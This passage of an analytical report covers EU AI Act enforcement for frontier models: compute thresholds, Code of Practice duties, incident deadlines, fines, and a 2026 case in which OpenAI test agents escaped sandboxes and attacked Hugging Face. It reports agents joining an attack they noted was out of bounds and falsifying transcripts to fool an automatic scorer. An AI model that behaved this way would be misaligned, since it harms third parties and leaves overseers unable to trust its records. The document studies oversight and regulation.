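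Binding duties probably prevailed mainly because the Parliament could block the whole law. It insisted that the text include rules for these models, and an unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the joint paper was "a declaration of war". The Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter duties for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The Parliament got binding duties and fines, while the three governments got a code that developers help to write and strict duties for only a few models. This mix helps to explain why the deal still leaves so many decisions to the developer.

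### When a model falls under the strictest rules

A hypothetical American developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion wants to sell a new model, Tern, in Europe. Training Tern will take 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. If 20,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second, the training will last about six weeks.

The rules set two thresholds for computing power. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Tern needs 300 times that many operations. The Commission's *Article 51* sets the threshold for the strictest duties at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore counts as a general-purpose AI model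 with systemic risk. Systemic risk here means a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights across the EU.

Computing power is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer can use a great deal of it and still produce a poor model, while a rival with better methods can build a more dangerous one with less. But the developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will use before starting work, when there is no model to test yet. The threshold is therefore better for flagging models early than for measuring their danger. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the strictest category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

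The European Commission's *Article 52* requires Tern's developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Tern would pass 10²⁵ operations about two weeks into its training, but the developer already knows this from its plans, so it cannot wait until then. The wording leaves some room for judgement, because plans change and the developer has to decide when an intention is firm enough to count as knowledge.

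The developer may argue in its notification that Tern is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on what the model can do. A company whose expensive training run went badly might succeed by showing that the resulting model is weaker than older ones. Tern is one of the best models in the world, so its developer has little chance. If the Commission rejects the argument, Tern stays in the category and goes on a list that the Commission must publish and keep up to date.

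The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the strictest duties. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warn that the threshold could soon cover many more models unless the Commission updates it.

### What the Act itself requires

Tern's developer has the same basic duties as every developer of a general-purpose model under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must document how it trained and tested the model and show this to the AI Office on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training material. Developers that release a model openly, for anyone to download and change, do not have to provide the documentation or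 the explanations unless the model poses systemic risk. Tern does, so its developer would have to provide both even if it released the model openly.

Tern's place in the strictest category brings four more duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces from the Act:

- **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find its weaknesses.
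- **Risk mitigation.** It assesses systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use, and reduces them.
- **Incident reporting.** It keeps track of serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- **Cybersecurity.** It adequately protects the model and the computers that hold it.

The second duty helps explain the dispute over models that a developer uses only internally. Its words "the development" suggest that the Act covers accidents in training and testing, which fits the Commission's claim to act from the testing phase. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and Huijts's doubts fit that definition. If Tern's agents broke into another company a month before the model's release, its developer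 would probably rely on the definition, and a court might have to decide whether the Act applied.

The four duties are also very general. The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough, how small a risk has to be, or how many days count as "undue delay". A court could eventually answer such questions, but the developer needs the answers before it releases Tern.

### From framework to release under the Code

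The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in more detail what a developer that signs it will do over the whole life of a model. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote the chapter, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of another. When Bengio signed the letter of summer 2026, he was therefore asking the Commission to enforce rules he had helped to write.

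Tern's developer begins with a framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risks across its models. If it notifies the Commission about Tern on 1 March, it has to confirm the framework by 29 March and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework describes levels of risk and the safeguards the developer would need at each one. It also estimates when the developer will have a model that reaches a higher level than any of its existing ones. At least once a year, the developer checks whether the framework is still good enough and whether its staff have followed it.

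While Tern is training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time training passes another 10²⁵ operations. Before releasing Tern, it must carry out a full assessment, which starts with a list of possible risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also consider other risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights, but it decides whether any of these is systemic for Tern. The politicians who wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 feared that developers would be free to ignore such risks. The final Code at least requires developers to consider them and report how they did so.

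The developer then analyzes each danger. It works out how the harm could happen and tests the model, partly with open-ended experiments that may reveal unexpected abilities. It might compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without Tern's help. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

The Code lets firms give these estimates in words or numbers. The firm in the worked example, facing a 1% chance of €50 billion of harm, could call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high". When there is little data, using words may be more honest than making up a figure. But "unlikely" could also mean 0.3%, which would make the same precaution look too expensive.

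Finally, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It has to use measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. Suppose its framework puts a model in a higher level of biological risk if beginners can complete 50% of the steps in a laboratory exercise with the model's help. With Tern's help, they complete 44%. A margin of ten percentage points would move Tern to the higher level, where it needs stronger safeguards, but a margin of five would not. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate, but the developer chooses its size, as well as the exercise and the 50% threshold.

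This is the most important judgement that the EU leaves to developers. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies also promised to choose their own thresholds, but nobody could make them justify their choice. Tern's developer must now explain to the AI Office why its thresholds keep the risks acceptable. Officials can challenge the explanation, but they may struggle to prove that a five-point margin was too small, especially since nobody yet knows the right number.

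If the developer concludes that the risks are not acceptable, it may not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw Tern as necessary, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Code makes no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead. Anthropic signed the Code, so on this point it seems to have promised the EU more than it now promises in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, though how much more depends on which risks Anthropic calls acceptable.

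The cybersecurity duty works similarly. The developer names the attackers that Tern's protection should withstand, including outsiders and disloyal staff, and then adopts measures to stop them. It may replace many of the measures listed in the Code with others that do the same job. A model needs no such protection if it is weaker than one anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

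### Outside evaluators and the model report

Outside evaluators are also supposed to test Tern before its release. The developer can skip this if Tern is about as safe as a model that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

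After the release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Tern's most capable version. Some must also be able to study a version with as few safeguards as possible, since safeguards can hide what a model could do for someone who removes them. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. Except in rare cases, it cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

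These protections would make it harder to hide unfavorable findings. But the developer publishes the criteria for selecting evaluators and judges the applications, so it could favor lenient evaluators. The Code has no equivalent to the random assignment and central payment used in the Gujarat experiment.

The AI Office should also receive a model report before Tern goes on the market. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that explanation wrong. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can examine more than the scores. It must also describe how it intends to develop Tern over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems. This could give the AI Office an early view of recursive self-improvement, though only as an outline in the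 developer's words.

The Code does not make the developer wait for a reply, so the developer could send the report in the evening and release Tern the next morning, before any official had read it. The public still benefits because the developer commits to a written explanation before anyone knows how the release will turn out. If Tern later causes harm, investigators can compare what the developer knew with what it claimed.

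### How quickly a developer must report an incident

The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, which are shorter for some kinds of harm:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---:|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
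| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must report an incident even if it has only reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was involved, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes for incidents affecting infrastructure. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

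The deadlines run from the day the developer learns its model was involved. If criminals use Tern to shut down a hospital's computers and Tern's developer finds out three months later, a report two days after that is on time. A developer that monitors its model badly has fewer incidents to report, at least until someone else discovers them. The Code requires monitoring after release to limit this, but the developer chooses most of the methods. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make honest reporting somewhat easier.

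### Who signed, and what refusing changes

Twenty-one companies have signed all three chapters of the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Besides the large developers, they include IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha and Mistral accepted a code backed by binding law less than two years after lobbying for a much softer approach. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model in the strictest category, so the safety chapter has little effect on them at present.

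Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed none of the chapters and argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

Meta has a point about the Code's level of detail, since nothing in the Act mentions a 30-day limit on delaying publication or five random samples from each test. But a company that dislikes these details can decline them without losing access to the European market, because the binding duties are in the Act, as Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, stressed just before the Code appeared. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting and wanted strong rules.)

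If Tern's developer refused to sign the Code, it would have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of meeting the Act's duties. For example, it could submit its own safety policy with a comparison showing that the policy protects people as well as the Code would. It would have more freedom, but also more work and less certainty that the Commission would accept the result. The Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden, and it must consider commitments under the Code when setting a fine, which may reduce a signatory's fine.

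Signing the Code does not prove that a developer has obeyed the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as giving signatories a presumption of conformity, like the one a toy manufacturer gets by following the relevant standard. However, Article 53 reserves that presumption for official European standards, and the Code itself describes adherence as less than conclusive evidence. The Commission could therefore find that Tern's developer followed the Code fully and still broke the Act, although it would have to explain why a code it had approved was not good enough. A signatory that ignores part of the Code has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its easiest way of showing that it complied.

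### From an alert to a withdrawal

A few months after Tern's release, some scientists find that it is much better at attacking power grids than its developer reported. If they belong to the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, they can try to have the panel issue a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the strictest category. According to Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a majority of all members must support an alert, so at least 31 of the 60 would have to agree.

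The majority rule makes a false alarm less likely, but it could delay a warning that only a few specialists fully understand. Even a unanimous panel cannot oblige the Commission to act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it gained its enforcement powers. The panel can hardly have filled the gap in enforcement, because when that year ended in August 2026, the Commission announced that the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

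A company that has built a product on Tern can also complain if it thinks the developer has broken the rules, using the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Employees can use the AI Office's secure whistleblower tool. The AI Office can start asking questions without waiting for any of these warnings.

To check whether a developer is complying with the AI Act, the European Commission would probably begin by talking to it. If that failed, the Commission could use Article 91 of the Act to request the model's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission has to give a reason for the request and set a deadline. It can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be safe. The developer remains responsible for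 the answers when its lawyers write them.

The AI Office may also test Tern itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member countries. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows this when the documents leave doubt about whether the developer complies, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for source code as well as ordinary access to the model, and a developer that withholds access risks a fine. The AI Office can therefore see things that no customer can, and it doesn't depend on the developer's choice of evaluator.

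If the tests raise serious and well-founded concern about attacks on power grids, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, perhaps by making Tern refuse certain requests. It can also ask the developer to restrict Tern, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these "requests", but refusing one can lead to a fine. If the developer offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding by a formal decision. This makes the promise a credible commitment, unlike the White House promises and the Seoul commitments.

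However, Article 93 does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. It lets the Commission ask for measures to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which makes foreign developers appoint a representative in the EU. Under a strict reading, the Commission could more easily order the developer to complete its copyright policy than to carry out a missing safety test, because it can request that a risk be reduced only after an evaluation. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes, is broader and treats such requests as a general means of enforcing the duties. The omission may have little practical effect, because the Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55. But a developer's lawyers could use it to dispute a request while Tern stays on the market.

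### Whether a €600 million fine would deter

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some news reports wrongly give 7%. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, that higher ceiling applies to companies that use AI for purposes the Act forbids altogether. For Tern's developer, the calculation is simple:

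3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million would set the ceiling only for a company with a turnover below €500 million. In *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the law firm Freshfields reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. If that reading is right, a developer could not lower the ceiling by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. It must first share its preliminary findings and let the company respond, and the fine must be proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Because the Commission has to show intent or negligence, fines work best against a developer that skipped a compulsory test. It would be much harder to fine one whose honest staff misjudged an unclear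 result, although the conflict of interest has its subtlest effect in such cases.

Even against a skipped test, €600 million may not be enough. It is about eleven days of the developer's sales. In the worked example, testing cost €200 million and the delay lost the firm another €400 million to a rival, so skipping the precaution gained it €600 million before any damages. If the firm could pay for all the harm, damages would on average cost it €500 million of this when every victim could prove who was responsible, and less when fewer could. The chance of the highest fine would have to exceed the following figures to make skipping unprofitable:

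| Victims who can prove the firm's responsibility | Gain from skipping, after damages | Chance of a €600 million fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | €100 million | 17% |
| One in five | €500 million | 83% |
| None | €600 million | 100% |

So the same fine can be a strong deterrent or almost useless, depending on how well liability works. If no victim can prove a claim, even a guaranteed fine only takes away what the firm gained. The figures assume the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which a court might find disproportionate for a first offence.

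Rapid growth weakens the fine further, because the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover. If Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold over the whole of 2026, as it did in the first nine months, the highest fine the Commission could impose that year would be about 0.23% of 2026 revenue. The maximum for a decision in 2027 could be based on the higher 2026 revenue, so a slower case can lead to a larger fine.

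The Commission doesn't have to rely on fines alone, though. Suppose a quarter of the developer's turnover, €5 billion a year, comes from Europe and depends on Tern. If the Commission ordered Tern's withdrawal, the developer would lose more in a little over six weeks than the highest fine would cost it. It would lose less if customers could go back to one of its older models, but rivals would have time to win them over. The developer might doubt that the Commission would go that far, because European companies and hospitals that rely on Tern would suffer too. A temporary restriction on Tern's most dangerous abilities would hurt them less, so the developer would have more reason to believe the Commission would impose one.

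## What the first months of enforcement showed

The Commission's first hard case began inside OpenAI in July 2026, about three weeks before the AI Office could enforce the rules. Most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so the case also tests the scope of the AI Act.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, isolated environments with no internet access. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see everything the models could do.

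From 8 July, agents found ways onto the internet and left each other messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran programs on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

Two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that started it mostly had impossible tasks, and they were looking for clues about how the test awarded points. Agents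 often noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but took part anyway. They gained nothing from it, because OpenAI's scoring did not work as they had assumed.

OpenAI's longer technical report shows how many chances the company had to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
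| 27 June | Security staff trace suspicious activity to a test, but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline; cyber tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
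| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

So Hugging Face raised the alarm before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

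If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied here, it ran from 20 July, and OpenAI's first report was due on 25 July. That was two weeks after the break-in began and nine days after Hugging Face made it public. A regulator that relies on developers' reports may therefore learn of an attack after the public does, even if the developer meets every deadline.

Most of the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had six days on the company's premises, took no payment and received more than a thousand transcripts. But their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI's account is probably accurate, since the company had little reason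 to invent a story that makes its security team look slow, but it may be incomplete.

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, and two days before enforcement began, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, Anthropic's testing partner Irregular had set up the test wrongly and given the model a real internet connection when it should have been working in a simulation. The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI, but the organisations affected had no more say in what happened.

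### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

Lawyers quickly disputed whether the Commission could act on either case. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some of them think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Huijts reaches much the same conclusion about internal research models.

Their best argument is Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their developer places them on the market or puts them into service, as quoted by Apollo Research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also makes an exception for research and prototypes. Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act, repeats this exception in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage as a research prototype that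 it did not intend to release, which fits this exception closely.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it would be a stretch to apply that phrase to the agents' escape from a laboratory, even though they attacked a real company. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, such as trying out a recruitment tool on actual applicants.

Apollo Research, which now has evaluators inside OpenAI, reads the exemption more narrowly than Huijts. It argues that the Act exempts experiments and training before deployment but applies once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. The Act could therefore cover an unreleased model that a developer's engineers rely on for their daily work. This would matter a great deal if developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. It is unclear whether this reading would cover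 the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still testing the agents.

Several passages in the Act and the Code support the Commission's claim that its powers begin at the testing phase:

- Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use.
- Recital 114 expects developers of models with systemic risk to take appropriate measures over a model's whole life cycle.
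- Recital 115 expects them to report a serious incident that the "development or use" of a model causes.
- The Code's safety and security chapter defines the life cycle to include development before a model goes on the market, and applies its commitment on incident reporting to all of it.

The third item probably helps the Commission most, because what happened was an accident during development. The legislators seem to have had such accidents in mind, and it would be odd if the duty to report them began only after the model went on sale.

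These passages have less legal force than they appear to. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot override an article, and Article 2(8) is quite clear. The Code commits its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to manage safety during development, but it cannot extend the law either. Article 55 is binding, but it applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the definition of those models makes an exception for prototypes.

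The two sides can be partly reconciled if "development" in Article 55 refers only to models that eventually reach the market. The developer of such a model would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of training and testing it, while a prototype that never left the laboratory would remain exempt. This reading gives every passage some meaning, but it also lets a developer avoid the duties for its most dangerous model by never putting it on the market, which seems perverse when the danger is that the model escapes.

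If a prototype is considered entirely on its own, the lawyers who think the Act does not apply have the stronger argument. The Commission's case depends on a court giving more weight to the law's purpose than to the wording of the exemption. EU judges sometimes do this, but a regulator would be unwise to count on it.

### If a version was already on sale

The Commission may not need to win that argument, because a second model took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI contrasted Sol with "an even more capable" model that it had not released, which implies that Sol was already available. Sol's agents played the smaller part, but they copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

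If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market by July, the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer covered it, because that exemption ends when a model goes on the market. If Sol also belongs in the strictest category, as its capabilities suggest, the duties in Article 55 applied to it. OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that the tested version was a different product because it lacked the safeguards of the version it sold. OpenAI chose to remove those safeguards, and if a model needs safeguards to behave safely, its developer should assess its risks without them.

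The prototype might lose its exemption too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life cycle begins with its large initial training run, and whatever the same developer later builds on that run counts as the same model. If OpenAI had trained one large model and made one version for customers and another for research, then on the Commission's approach, placing the customer version on the market would bring the research version under the Act. If the prototype came from a separate training run, it would remain a different model.

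OpenAI has described the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol. That does not show whether the two share a training run, but the AI Office could find out with a single question. OpenAI could still contest the Commission's approach, because the guidelines do not bind the courts.

Even if the Act covered both models, two other obstacles would remain. One is that both companies' incidents happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so a developer's lawyers would certainly object to a fine. The Commission would have a stronger case if it asked what the companies had done since then, such as whether they had corrected risk assessments that the attacks had proved wrong.

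The other obstacle is that Hugging Face is an American company, and the Act is concerned with risks to the EU. According to Uuk, the November letter to the European Council stated that AI systems had attacked European computers during loss-of-control incidents. That may be true, but in the same month the Commission was still asking the companies which incidents had affected Europe.

### The requests for information

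After the attacks became public, the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It took its first formal step in late August.

Sources disagree about the exact date. A commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had already received requests. (29 August was also a Saturday.)

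According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of questions, one of which covered how developers secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how developers monitor them after release. In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that these questions had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

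The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training material nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. They were asked to provide the summary and explain how they respect copyright.

The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This gives developers a reason to talk to the AI Office voluntarily, which helps when the office has few officials. But the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request, and a developer that has only had voluntary meetings may never have had to answer such a request.

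The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading because they were not simple to answer. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model for ignoring such a request, though the title might suggest that replying is optional, as it is for some simple requests about AI systems. Agence Europe had reported Virkkunen's promise that requests would become mandatory in August, and they did, at least formally.

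By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests. Constantin cites a Euronews report that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. It is unclear whether the two companies were already in the August round, because Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached them in October. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, according to the European Commission. The experts discussed whether models were becoming harder to monitor and how far AI was improving itself.

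On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about the incidents. Three days later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents and answered the first questions, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that there had been incidents at other companies too, and that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

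In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and where the EU was affected. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, and whether new models really were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. The last two subjects bear on models that the companies have yet to release. Questions about them are also easier to defend in court than an attempt to punish what happened in July.

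Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month, though the decision could slip to January. The sources thought the attacks might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which suggests that the Commission intends to rely on Article 55 despite the research exemption.

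At the time of those reports, the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation of any model under Article 92, an order to reduce a risk, or a fine. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies.

### How much questions can do

The requests about training material reached companies that had stayed away from the AI Office's informal talks. Receiving a letter matters less than whether those companies have now published their summaries, but a purely voluntary scheme would probably not have reached them.

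Requests from the AI Office could also fill the gaps in the outside investigation of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how the company had handled the warnings of May and June. If the Act applies, the AI Office can ask who saw the warnings, who decided the test could continue, and what has changed since. If the Act does not apply, a developer could refuse by arguing that the question concerns an exempt activity, and a court might agree.

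Still, a written answer can contain only what the company knows. One team at OpenAI had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. If an official had asked them about it then, they would have answered honestly but given no useful information. Records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than the staff. Regulators who request logs therefore need people who can tell whether the logs are genuine.

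According to The Decoder, METR has said that a proper investigation of such an incident would have to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. This could take investigators weeks or months. Written questions can help them decide where to look, but somebody has to run experiments on the model to get the answers, so the Commission would probably have to use its power to evaluate models itself.

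Almost everything the public knows about the attack has come from the companies, from Hugging Face, and from researchers whom OpenAI invited in. OpenAI's report and the one by Wijk and colleagues appeared five weeks after OpenAI admitted its involvement. The Commission's specific questions about the incidents came more than fifteen weeks after that admission, and it has not published the replies. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first twelve days after the admission, and it may be learning things that it must keep confidential. But outsiders have so far learned more from voluntary disclosure than from enforcement, which counts somewhat against premise 4.

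The requests have not visibly changed how either company develops its models. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, but most of the pauses started before the AI Office sent its detailed questions, and the companies gave their own reasons for them. Fear of the regulator may have contributed. If so, the companies mostly feared what the Commission could do next, and that fear will fade if the Commission does nothing more than send letters.

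Four months is too soon to expect a fine. When the Digital Markets Act began to bind the largest platforms in March 2024, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Apple, Google's parent company and Meta within three weeks, but it did not fine Apple and Meta until April 2025. The AI Office has been slower to open proceedings. It also has a reason to be careful. Developers cannot currently be sure that Article 2(8) exempts them during the testing phase, and a hurried case that failed because of that article could leave this phase with less protection than it has now.

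Formal proceedings would therefore test premise 4 better than the letters did. They could also worsen relations with the United States, as Bloomberg notes. If the Commission eventually fines either company, the EU's courts may have to decide whether a developer is responsible for a model that escapes before anyone has bought it.

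## Whether the EU's approach can be a model for others

The EU can question OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, because they sell to Europeans. Their interest in European customers could also lead them to follow EU rules when serving people elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of influence the "Brussels Effect" in 2012.

People make two different claims about how EU rules spread. One is that companies follow them worldwide because that is cheaper than running two standards. Apple, for example, switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, although the law that forced the change was European. The other is that governments elsewhere copy the rules. Japan and Argentina, for example, adopted data protection laws similar to the EU's. Either can happen without the other. Americans got USB-C iPhones without a US law requiring them, and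 a country can copy an EU law that its companies then ignore.

### When one standard is cheaper than two

Bradford gives five conditions for companies to apply EU rules worldwide. The EU must have a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules. The target of those rules must be unable to move elsewhere, and it must be costly to make separate European and non-European versions of the product.

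Europe's AI market is large enough to keep developers selling there under EU rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts the combined American and European share of the world's AI spending at more than 50%. Suppose Tern's developer has €5 billion in European sales and keeps €2 billion of it after the cost of serving customers there. It will stay as long as the EU's rules cost it less than €2 billion a year, and the tests in the worked example cost only €200 million. Chinese developers have less reason to stay, because the largest Chinese technology companies do most of their business at home.

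A capable authority matters because companies adapt to rules they expect someone to enforce. Siegmann and Anderljung counted regulatory capacity among the EU's strengths. For frontier models it may be the weakest of the five conditions because the Commission, despite its strong legal powers, has only a few dozen people to evaluate models.

The rules also have to be stricter than those elsewhere. If the United States demanded more, companies would build to the American standard and the European one would change nothing. The AI Act is stricter than US federal policy, where the White House Accord on AI safety is not legally binding.

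Bradford bases her condition about moving away on the difference between capital, which investors can move to a country with lighter rules, and Europe's consumers, whom a company cannot move. A developer cannot avoid the Act by putting its headquarters in another country, because the Act applies if it has customers in Europe. But much of the dangerous work happens before a model has any customers. American developers already train and test their models mostly outside Europe, and the Act's research exemption may prevent the Commission from regulating that work.

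The cost of making a separate version of a frontier model for the EU depends on what the EU requires. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for cases where a developer has to make two versions diverge early in development and then maintain both. Suppose EU law required a developer to remove dangerous biology from a model's training material. A second version trained with that material would need its own training run, which might cost €500 million, so the developer would probably sell the safer model everywhere.

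A developer can much more easily split a filter that blocks dangerous requests, making it strict for users in Europe and looser for everyone else. Suppose a strict filter would annoy enough customers outside Europe to cost the developer €30 million a year, and running two settings would cost €10 million a year. The developer would then save €20 million a year by applying the strict filter only in Europe.

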